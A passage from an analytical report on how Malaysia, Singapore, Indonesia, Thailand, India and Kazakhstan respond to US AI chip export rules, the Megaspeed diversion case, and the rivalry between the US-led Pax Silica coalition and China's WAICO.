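The clause's status is now doubtful. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate, which removed much of Malaysia's reason to carry out its side of the agreement. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim still said on 1 December that negotiations were continuing and that the terms were subject to "the existing agreements".

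According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Anwar told parliament, when asked about the new chip restrictions, that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies. It would not accept conditions that barred companies from China or anywhere else from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump the same at a recent meeting in Manila. Anwar also described a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but this does not appear in the summary of the November rule. He may have been thinking of a separate trade demand.

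That position comes close to accepting safeguards while rejecting exclusion. Malaysia lets Washington decide where American chips go, but decides for itself who else may do business in Malaysia. It can therefore call itself neutral between Nvidia and Huawei while policing only Nvidia's products. In practice this neutrality somewhat favours Nvidia, because Malaysia's data centre operators want Nvidia chips and Huawei has few to spare. Anwar was also speaking to voters, and conceded that there was "no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

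On 18 November the Malaysian minister Johari told data centre operators to comply with the new rule and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified it. On 19 November a deputy minister told parliament that the government, with help from customs, would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, Malaysia told operators not to host them or lease them capacity.

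Johari also admitted that Malaysia could not enforce much by itself. He told parliament on 1 December that his officials did not know which companies were importing the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He had asked Washington for a list of the importers, which Malaysia would use to keep a public registry. Two weeks earlier he had said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips and could not act on accusations alone.

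This was more than a year and a half after Washington asked for every shipment to be tracked. The permit rule of July 2025 had therefore not given the government a record of who held the chips, and officials cannot notice that a server is missing if they never knew it arrived. Malaysia had signed a condition and written it into its rules, but was a long way from being able to check whether it was met.

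### Singapore and the Megaspeed case

Nvidia has at times billed about a fifth of its revenue to customers in Singapore. In February 2025 Singapore's government said that less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from goods delivered there, since many companies place orders in Singapore for servers that go elsewhere. Even so, many of the contracts and companies that someone diverting chips might use are in Singapore.

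The same month, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, worth about $390 million, went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said it was not certain that Malaysia was their final destination.

The prosecutors used Singapore's fraud law, which does not mention American controls. Ministers have said that Singapore is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export rules, but will not let companies use its name to evade them through deception. Sweden handled American demands similarly in 1951, when it did much of what Washington wanted but in its own way. Singapore's approach does not cover companies that honestly rent chips to Chinese customers, because they deceive nobody.

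Megaspeed rented out computing power from data centres in the region. According to Johnson, reports link Alice Huang to about $12 billion of chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) dates the start of the American investigation to 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list. At about the same time, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site together and interviewed Huang.

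BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026. It also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, one of which ChinaTechNews describes as an Alibaba subsidiary. BIS will by default refuse licences to sell to them. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

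Megaspeed says it did "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). China called the espionage claims groundless. Singapore and the United States are still investigating, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026), and Malaysia is looking into Megaspeed's Malaysian unit.

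If Megaspeed did divert chips, the failure was partly American. Nvidia sold the chips and BIS wrote the rules on them, and both knew more about the buyer than Singapore could have learned, since most of the goods went elsewhere. Singapore let American officials in to inspect and kept investigating. Refusing the inspection would have made the case harder to build, yet Singapore gets no better treatment under the new rule than if it had refused.

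### Indonesia and Thailand

The Indonesian island of Batam is less than an hour by ferry from Singapore, which has little land or power to spare for data centres. Batam's Nongsa Digital Park has attracted several operators, including DayOne, a Singapore-based company that began as the international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data centre firm. DayOne has worked there with Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund.

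A campus like this is hard to classify under the American licensing scheme. DayOne is headquartered in Singapore, but BIS now expects exporters to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Whether the exporter needs a licence also depends on who uses the building. It needs none if an American cloud company brings its own chips. If a local company installs Nvidia servers there instead, the exporter needs a licence for Indonesia and also has to consider how much of the capacity Chinese customers will rent.

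Indonesia has long lacked a comprehensive strategic trade law like those Singapore passed in 2002 and Malaysia in 2010. Its clearest commitment to Washington is the supplier clause in its 2026 trade agreement, which concerns telecoms networks and would not have stopped Indosat from serving INF Tech. The Indonesian government seems to have treated Indosat's arrangement with INF Tech as ordinary business, which it probably was under the rules of the time.

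Thailand has a 2019 law on trade in goods related to weapons of mass destruction, but it has been less visible than Malaysia on AI chips. It has welcomed both Chinese and American investors. Its investment board approved a large TikTok data hosting project in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are building cloud facilities there. TikTok's video recommendations would probably fall under the American exemption, so Thailand may lose less from the renting rule than a country whose Chinese tenants train models.

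In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and one of the seven companies that BIS blacklisted a year later is Thai. These cases provide little evidence of what the Thai government knew or did, and a few prosecutions are a poor measure of how many chips get through.

### Whether cooperation paid

Before the November rule, the four governments had cooperated to quite different degrees. Singapore had charged suspected diverters, admitted American inspectors and kept Huawei out of its national 5G networks. Malaysia had a permit system and had signed a promise to align with American controls. Indonesia had accepted a supplier clause, and Thailand had visibly done little. All four now face the same licence requirement. In the 1980s, by contrast, Washington granted licensing benefits to Austria, Finland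 and Switzerland in stages as their controls improved.

The rule is easier to read as a response to where the chips go than as a penalty for refusing to choose a side. Singapore is about as close to the United States as a non-ally can be, and the rule does not ask any of the four countries to drop Chinese suppliers. If the rule is about where the chips go, it is defensible. Singapore and Malaysia handle far more chips than their neighbours, which makes them more attractive to smugglers, and a friendly government is still a risk if it cannot track its country's chip imports. A licence requirement is also milder than a ban.

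Site visits alone would not have removed the need for licences. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, over servers that were sold to a Southeast Asian company and diverted to China. The prosecutors allege that the group set up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

The pressure also produced results. Within two weeks of the rule, Malaysia had ordered a review of shipments, cut off seven companies and proposed a registry of importers. It had done none of this in the previous sixteen months, when it had the permit rule but faced no penalty. This counts against the view that punishing a cooperative state only makes it resentful.

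But most of these measures are instructions and proposals, which a government can issue in a day. A working registry needs staff, money and a willingness to annoy investors for years, and officials deciding whether to fund one will want to know how it would benefit their country. The rule's summary explains how a country can be added to the list or downgraded, but gives no criteria for coming off it. An official in Singapore could reasonably conclude that helping with the Megaspeed inspection made no difference. In the bargaining model's terms, a penalty applied regardless of conduct lowers *p*, the chance that the supplier keeps supplying, by the same amount for a careful state as for a careless one.

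Other American decisions make the effort look even less worthwhile. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Malaysian customs officers may wonder why they should track chips through Johor that Washington might allow to be sold directly to Shanghai. The UAE got licence-free status in July after helping the United States in a war, an opportunity that Malaysia neither had nor wanted.

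For now the four countries have no good alternative to Nvidia, so they will probably keep complying whether or not they think the treatment is fair. That treatment would hurt Washington later if Huawei could export good chips in quantity to governments that had learned not to expect credit for their safeguards.

A reward need not be large. Companies in Malaysia want clearer guidance on the licences (The Star, *Clearer US chip rules sought*, 2026), and BIS could say which national controls would shorten the wait for one. It could also answer Johari's request by sharing importers' names, most of which it will soon have from licence applications and the monthly reports. Sharing them would remove Malaysia's best excuse for not checking, and would have few drawbacks beyond some loss of commercial confidentiality.

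## India's exclusion of Chinese suppliers without an alliance

India generally does not need a licence to import advanced chips, although Singapore and Malaysia now do, and it has shut out more Chinese technology than either country. It has banned hundreds of Chinese apps, screened Chinese investment and built its 5G networks without Huawei or ZTE. Yet it refuses to ally with the United States, buys Russian weapons and belongs to two international groups with China. The dates suggest that China's own conduct had more to do with these exclusions than American demands did. Otherwise, India would be the best example of a hedging state giving way to a forced choice.

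### From the border clash to the 5G trials

Indian officials distrusted Chinese telecoms equipment long before Washington campaigned against it. In 2010 the government held up purchases from Huawei and ZTE for several months over fears of spying, then let them resume under new security rules. In December 2019, more than a year into the American campaign, the telecoms minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, announced that all suppliers, including Huawei, could take part in India's 5G trials. President Trump raised 5G security on a visit to Delhi two months later, but India kept its policy.

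The first restriction, in April 2020, required government approval for any investment from a country that shares a land border with India. Similar rules already covered Pakistan and Bangladesh, so the change mainly affected China. Officials wanted to prevent cheap takeovers while the pandemic depressed share prices, and China's central bank had just raised its stake in a large Indian mortgage lender to about 1 percent.

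On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese troops fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps on national security grounds, including TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users. In July it made companies from neighbouring countries register and pass a security check before they could bid for public contracts. By the end of November it had banned more than 250 Chinese apps.

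In December 2020 the cabinet's security committee approved a directive for the telecoms industry. Since June 2021, operators have had to buy new equipment from "trusted sources" approved by a committee under the deputy national security adviser. The directive does not name China, and operators could keep the Huawei and ZTE equipment they already had.

The operators Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea first applied to run their 5G trials with Chinese suppliers, then reapplied without them. In May 2021 the government approved trials with Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and a state research centre. It never announced a ban on Huawei. Commercial 5G service began in October 2022 without Chinese equipment suppliers.

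### Chinese threat or American pressure

The border clash explains the app bans. Washington had not asked India to ban TikTok, and Trump did not try to ban it in the United States until August 2020. The investment rule had no obvious American origin either. It came before the clash, so India was already wary of Chinese ownership.

The 5G decision is harder to explain because two relevant events came between Prasad's announcement and the approved trials. Indian soldiers died in the clash at Galwan, and the American chip restrictions of May 2020 gave Indian operators, like British officials, reason to doubt Huawei's future products. The clash probably did most to change India's policy, since the government acted against Chinese companies in several unrelated fields at once, while the American restrictions made Huawei easier to give up.

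Christie and colleagues found no link between a country's distance from Beijing and its policy on Huawei. But distance is a poor measure of the threat a country faces from China. Delhi is farther from Beijing than Bangkok is, yet India, unlike Thailand, has a border dispute with China.

The events of 2025 are a better test of whether India was acting to please Washington. In August the United States doubled its tariff on most Indian goods to 50 percent to punish India for buying Russian oil. Days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China for the first time in seven years, after India and China had settled some of their border disputes the previous October. India now had a quarrel with Washington and better relations with Beijing, but it still did not let Huawei into its 5G networks. In Vietnam, by contrast, Chinese suppliers had won 5G contracts within weeks of the American tariff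 announcement.

India has been less firm on investment. In July 2025 Reuters reported that a government think tank, NITI Aayog, had proposed letting Chinese companies take stakes of up to 24 percent without the special approval. Indian manufacturers want Chinese capital and engineers, whereas telecom operators can get good 5G equipment from Europe and South Korea. India's exclusions cover networks, apps and ownership, but most trade continues, and India still buys more goods from China than from any other country.

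India did not want Chinese suppliers as a fallback for its networks, so its decision to exclude them is weak evidence of how Malaysia or the UAE would respond to an American demand to do the same.

### Chips, clouds and models

Washington did not require India to break with China in exchange for advanced chips. BIS put India in the favoured Country Group A:5 in 2018, eight years before it admitted the UAE. By then India had joined three of the four multilateral export control regimes. China opposes India's entry to the fourth, which covers nuclear suppliers. India earned its status largely through its own export controls, as Austria and Finland had in the 1980s, though Washington also wanted a partner against China.

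The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, subsidises computing power for Indian start-ups and researchers. Private companies buy and run the chips, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the rental cost. The pool had grown to about 38,000 chips by late 2025, nearly four times the 10,000 first planned, and in February 2026 the government promised another 20,000. Nvidia supplies most of the chips in the pool, and other American companies supply most of the rest.

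American cloud companies promised much larger sums. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam. In December Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion over four years, and Amazon pledged $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses, including retail. The companies made these pledges during the tariff dispute and before India had joined any American technology coalition, so they cannot have been a reward for joining. India's February 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres.

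The two governments have also signed a series of technology agreements. They launched an initiative on critical and emerging technology in 2023, replaced it with one called TRUST in February 2025, and added an "AI Opportunity Partnership" a year later. These agreements promise cooperation on computing, chips and research, but none obliges India to give up Chinese models.

India is funding its own AI models. The IndiaAI Mission gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to about 4,000 Nvidia chips, and in February 2026 Sarvam released two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. They are much less capable than the best American models.

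Indians also use Chinese models. Lu and Winter-Levy list India among the 140 markets where DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded soon after its release. They add that Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly handle 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali and Urdu, compared with twelve for Meta's Llama 4. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to protect users' data. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office devices.

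The minister's plan suggests that India objects more to Chinese control over data than to Chinese technology. Local hosting keeps user data out of China, but it does not remove any political slant or hidden flaw that the developer trained into the model.

Price is a strong reason to keep the Chinese option. In the Economic Times in July 2026, Kapoor and Saad, of India's Institute for Competitiveness, compared the prices of a million output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.87 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, about 34 times as much. Kapoor and Saad also thought American models were an insecure choice, because the United States had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos model. They recommended using a mix of suppliers in the short term and investing in Indian models for the long term.

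### Joining Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on the supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, without India. The opposition Congress party criticised the Modi government for being left out. India joined on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit it was hosting in New Delhi and two weeks after a trade framework that cut the American tariff to 18 percent. (The US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on the day India signed.)

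According to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026), the foreign ministry explained the signing as a commitment to resilient supply chains, critical minerals, "trusted compute" and new AI technology. The ministry did not mention China. US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who runs the coalition, said more bluntly that both countries were rejecting "weaponised dependency" and "blackmail".

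Helberg was referring to rare earth magnets, which electric vehicles need. India gets 80 to 90 percent of its supply from China, according to Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026). In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earth elements, and the next month its magnet exports to India fell to a five-year low. When China resumed sales, it required Indian companies to certify that they would not re-export the materials to the United States, a condition similar to what India had promised Washington about American technology in 1984. The companies complied because they had nowhere else to buy, even though India was excluding Chinese suppliers.

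Critics in India have mostly doubted that Pax Silica will deliver much. Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations, called it "a loose framework" but supported joining, because India cannot build a chip industry alone. Jeffrey Bean of the Observer Research Foundation's American arm warned that if every country tries to build its own mineral processing, all of them will probably fail. In September Business Standard reported that the coalition's investment fund had not yet met the expectations set at its launch. Kapoor and Saad's preference for mixed suppliers implies a different worry, that blocs could keep India from choosing its own suppliers.

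India went further on 15 November, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other nations. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence or control". They also called themselves "aligned partners", an unusual phrase for India to endorse.

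The declaration's commitments are still vague. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the text does not name China, list barred suppliers or promise anyone access to controlled technology. Singapore also signed the declaration, and four days later it came under the new American chip licensing rule.

### Ties with Russia, and China's AI organisation

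India kept its other memberships. It belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group led by China and Russia, and in 2026 it chairs BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes both countries. At the September summit in New Delhi, BRICS members expressed serious concern about unilateral tariffs (Hindustan Times, *Terror, tariffs and AI*, 2026) and declared full support for China's presidency in 2027 (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026).

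India stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in July 2026. The 29 founding members include Russia and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The other four original BRICS members all joined. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) argues that India risks isolating itself while relying on Washington, whose policies keep shifting.

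American pressure is unlikely to explain India's decision to stay out of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body* reports officials saying before the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's 2025 summit that India would welcome talks on AI governance but not join WAICO. Pax Silica did not yet exist, and India's relations with Washington were at their worst in years. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a month after WAICO's founding, the State Department had prepared a letter telling 35 countries, including India, to choose between the American and Chinese frameworks. By then India had already decided not to join.

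India has found it much harder to accept a demand to give up Russian suppliers. In 2018 it signed a contract worth more than $5 billion for Russia's S-400 air defence system, despite an American law that threatens buyers of Russian weapons with sanctions. Washington sanctioned Turkey, a NATO ally, for buying the same system, but not India.

### Conditions accepted and refused

India has accepted American terms most readily on export controls. In the trade framework of February 2026 it agreed to cooperate with the United States on export controls and investment screening. Enforcement is weaker where Russia is concerned, so a state that has excluded Chinese suppliers may still let chips through to another American rival. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia that year. The model holds eight AI chips, so the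 shipments may have contained nearly 9,000. When Washington sanctioned 19 other Indian companies that month over supplies to Russia, India's foreign ministry said they appeared to have broken no Indian law.

India conceded nothing by meeting American wishes on telecoms suppliers, because its own rule came first. But an Indian committee decides which sources to trust, and no public agreement with Washington prevents it from approving Huawei.

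India's willingness to let Americans supervise its chips is mostly untested. Because India needs no licence for ordinary imports, BIS has had few chances to attach security conditions, and there is no public record of anything like the American guards who watched the Cray supercomputer in New Delhi. The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also applies in India, but India has few such customers to lose. Alibaba closed its Indian data centres in 2024.

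India has conceded less on data and trade. Since 2018 its central bank has required companies to store payment data in India, and a 2023 law lets the government restrict transfers of personal data abroad. In the trade framework, India agreed only to work towards rules on digital trade, and it kept protecting its dairy farmers. Trump said India had promised to stop buying Russian oil, but India never publicly confirmed this.

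Washington has not publicly asked India to limit its own AI models. If it did, India would probably refuse. CFR's *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* describes a deep concern in New Delhi that others are using new technologies to freeze the current order and deny rising powers room to grow. India objected on similar grounds to American demands for inspections at all its nuclear sites, though it accepted inspectors at Tarapur. It might likewise accept American checks on a particular data centre that uses American chips.

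## Pax Silica, China's rival organisation and exclusive membership

When India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, the coalition had no rule against belonging to Chinese-led organisations. By August, American officials had drafted a letter that would make partners choose between Pax Silica and rival bodies, plainly meaning the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had launched in July. Earlier exclusion demands had mostly concerned equipment and investors, but this one concerned membership, so a government could comply and still buy from Huawei.

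### What Pax Silica's signatories promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long, and almost every sentence expresses a belief or an intention. The signatories "encourage" joint work on everything from refining minerals to building AI models, and they "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no timetable, inspections, penalties or procedure for expelling a member.

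Two passages in the Pax Silica declaration come closest to setting real conditions for signatories. In the first, signatories recognise that they should cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology, which is a weak safeguard because each government keeps its own policies. In the second, they call for fewer "excessive dependencies" and more trade with reliable suppliers, which only weakly excludes other suppliers. Neither passage names China, and the UAE signed while Huawei was still supplying its phone network.

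The lack of a treaty doesn't explain this weakness. CoCom had no treaty either, but its members kept common control lists and could veto each other's sales.

Washington added a looser tier in June 2026, when 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement, at a summit. They endorsed light regulation, cross-border venture capital and joint research on energy and minerals, and said they would explore exporting AI technology together. They also welcomed open models as well as closed ones if they are "trusted", but did not define the word. A government could sign the statement without joining the coalition. Estonia did so and became an observer, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

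The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which India also signed, is a little more concrete. As Times of Oman summarises it, the signatories agreed to protect both technology that would give a hostile power a military, intelligence or economic advantage and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They plan five working groups, including one on supply-chain security hubs and one on the security of advanced AI. The State Department described the result as "a common baseline and a path to act on it". A working group could eventually produce something like CoCom's lists, but the declaration leaves enforcement to national governments.

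### Who joined and what they gained

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven members, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology policy think tank ITIF. *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, by the consultants Heidlage and Kolluru, lists Israel, the Netherlands and the UAE as attending the launch without signing, so Israel may have signed slightly later.

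| Period | New signatories | Total by the end |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | 7 |
| January to early May 2026 | India, Qatar, the UAE, Finland, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden, among others | 15 |
| May to August 2026 | Kazakhstan, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile and the European Union, among others | 25 |

The May total comes from The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), and the August total from ITIF. Counts vary slightly. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, although Taiwan was only an observer at the launch. The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, which joined early.

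Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to a Reuters report republished by TechCentral. When the coalition began, Heidlage and Kolluru expected more, including advanced chips and some relief from export controls. Membership alone has not brought that relief. Singapore was a founding member, but the licensing rule of November 2026 treats it like Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which had not joined. The UAE did get licence-free chips, but BIS justified that on other grounds, such as the UAE's help in the war on Iran.

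In a critique published by CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, Christopher Cytera called Pax Silica's entry criteria unclear and its commitments vague. Cytera also thought Washington had chosen its first partners more for political trust than for their place in the supply chain. Bean acknowledges the complaint that the coalition is non-binding and unfocused, but still defends it.

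### What WAICO offers

The Chinese government proposed WAICO at an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its stated aims were to promote joint innovation, widen developing countries' access to AI and coordinate rules and technical standards while respecting differences between national policies. Xi Jinping launched it at the next year's conference on 17 July 2026. The 29 founding members include China, Russia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Kazakhstan.

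According to Kapoor and Saad, Xi argued in the launch speech that no single country should dominate AI and presented China's open models as a way to give developing countries a fair share. Kapoor and Saad expect WAICO to increase China's influence over AI rules and to spread Chinese technology through training and sharing. They are wary of it but mention no requirement that members give up American technology or leave American initiatives.

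WAICO's members signed an agreement to establish an organisation, which is more formal than a declaration of shared beliefs. But joining gives a country little that it could not get from outside. Anyone can already download the weights of DeepSeek's models, and Chinese cloud companies sell to non-members. Membership would be much more valuable if Beijing restricted foreign access to its best models, as Reuters reports it is considering, and then exempted WAICO's members. A country would then lose a lot by giving up its membership.

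### The change in the American position

Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, at first rejected exclusivity. At an event in January 2026 he showed no interest in a "purity test" for partners that worked with China, and said that anyone who applied one would "quickly run out of friends", according to *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026). But his ambitions were already competitive. In a speech on Pax Silica at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, he called for American-led systems to become the global default and accused opponents of using dependency "as a leash".

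On 14 August Reuters revealed the draft letter, which was addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, including those that had never joined Pax Silica. The draft urged governments to "choose deliberately" and said that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and said that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". An unnamed American official told Reuters that the point was that "you can't have it both ways".

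The State Department would not comment on the leak, and by early December no report had appeared that it had sent the letter. According to published summaries, the San Francisco Declaration does not prohibit joining Chinese organisations. Washington may have dropped the idea, postponed it because President Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen that same week in November, or delivered the message privately. In any case, every intended recipient learned from the leak what at least some American officials wanted.

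The wording does not name China or WAICO, so a government could insist that WAICO's expectations do not conflict with Pax Silica's. The demand is also much narrower than the one over 5G, because a member could leave WAICO and still run Chinese models in a data centre that Alibaba built.

In the bargaining model's terms, a state that gives up WAICO loses very little of its fallback, *b*, because it can still buy from China. It mainly risks *x*, the harm from offending Beijing. A government that never joined has given China little to object to, whereas one that leaves because Washington told it to has insulted China publicly. India and the UAE would therefore risk almost nothing by complying with the letter, while Kazakhstan would risk a great deal.

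### Kazakhstan in both bodies

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July. Reuters found no other country that had joined both. The State Department had celebrated Kazakhstan as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica, and officials in Washington were alarmed when it also joined WAICO.

Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia, and its declared foreign policy is "multi-vector", meaning it seeks useful relations with every major power without exclusive ties to any. Joining both bodies fits that policy, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana. Kazakhstan had broken no promise to Washington, since the Pax Silica Declaration doesn't mention other memberships. The letter would have added a demand for exclusivity after Kazakhstan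 had signed, much as Washington in effect did to Egypt over the Aswan dam.

Washington would find it awkward to expel Kazakhstan. The country mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025, and its uranium made up 28 percent of deliveries to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada's. It also processes beryllium, tantalum and niobium, metals that advanced industry needs. Expulsion would end Kazakhstan's access to shared investment projects, but Kazakhstan and American utilities would still want the uranium trade to continue.

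The Times of Central Asia argues that what matters is what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO, and whether that affects particular Pax Silica projects. On that view, Washington would do better to attach conditions to projects. For example, a Kazakh mining group plans a plant that would produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and has a long-term deal to supply it to a trading arm of Japan's Mitsubishi. China dominates gallium production and has restricted exports, so a contract like this reduces the dependence that worries Washington, whether or not Kazakh diplomats attend meetings in Shanghai.

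However, such contracts do not address everything Washington might fear from a member of both organisations. If a Pax Silica working group drew up a confidential list of weak points in members' ports and chip supply, American officials would have good reason to keep it from a government that also consults Beijing on AI. They could do so by limiting who joins the group. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, which set up the groups, though that may only reflect who came to what the State Department called a founders' retreat.

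Kazakhstan did not visibly give way after the leak. Its embassy in Washington did not reply to Reuters. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, described growing pressure on it to choose. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe, asked in *Pax Silica или WAICO* whether Kazakhstan could "sit on two chairs". In *Experts*, a September article in the Kazakh newspaper The Astana Times, Kemelova (2026) still presented the double membership as balancing that might challenge the old logic of great-power rivalry.

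### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica as of September 2026. Wong and colleagues point out that both have long had security ties with the United States. Those ties only partly explain membership, because Thailand is an American treaty ally and had not joined.

How much each country stood to lose by offending China probably explains more. The Philippines has a bitter dispute with China in the South China Sea and has been opening bases to American forces, so it had little Chinese goodwill left to protect. Singapore has more to lose, but it signed when Helberg was telling partners they could keep working with China. Malaysia's former trade minister has said that its neutrality includes getting chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Electrical and electronic goods make up 44.3 percent of Malaysia's exports, so it can't easily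 offend buyers on either side. Chinese companies have a large presence in Thailand's electronics and electric vehicle industries. The entry criteria were also unclear, so Washington may never have asked some of these governments to join.

Indonesia is attracting American chips without joining Pax Silica. Wong and colleagues describe a planned 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam that is to run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027. The Australian company Firmus will operate it, and Singapore's DayOne is a co-developer. Neither company is American, so the exporter probably needs a licence under the November rule. Joining Pax Silica would not remove that requirement, as Singapore's treatment shows.

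Vietnam was also outside Pax Silica in September, although Washington had obtained a pledge from it in 2020 to avoid Huawei. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the UAE and Qatar as members in June, but not Saudi Arabia. The UAE and Qatar both signed Pax Silica in January and the San Francisco Declaration in November. If Reuters was right that only Kazakhstan had joined both bodies, the UAE, Qatar, India, Singapore and the Philippines were outside WAICO in mid-August.

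Membership is a weak indicator of a Gulf state's dealings with Chinese companies. Qatar is a member, although it has made no public break with them on the scale of G42's. Saudi Arabia's Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment, but the kingdom is not on the June list.

### The protests in Manila

The strongest public resistance to Pax Silica has come from a member state, the Philippines, whose government has agreed to develop an industrial and data centre hub at New Clark City on a site the size of some 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica and that tens of thousands of people have protested. Government estimates put the hub's water use at up to 90 million litres a day. Opponents fear that it will strain water and electricity supplies and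 displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

These complaints concern land and water much more than any choice between Washington and Beijing. One large protest outside the American embassy took place on 13 August, the day before Reuters revealed the draft letter, so the letter can't have caused it. The movement could still affect whether the Philippines keeps its commitments. Signing the declaration required no sacrifice from Manila, but the hub harms local people, who can organise against it and vote. If Washington also told the Philippines which organisations it could join, opponents could object to the loss of sovereignty as well.

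### The arguments about exclusive membership

Officials who want exclusivity argue mainly that it would make members' commitments believable. Any government can sign a 500-word statement of good intentions, so its signature is almost no evidence of what it will do. If joining meant giving up something that China offers, only governments that valued the partnership would join, and members could share more with one another. The American official who spoke to Reuters found it hard to see how a country could be a credible partner in one technology system while signing up to a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

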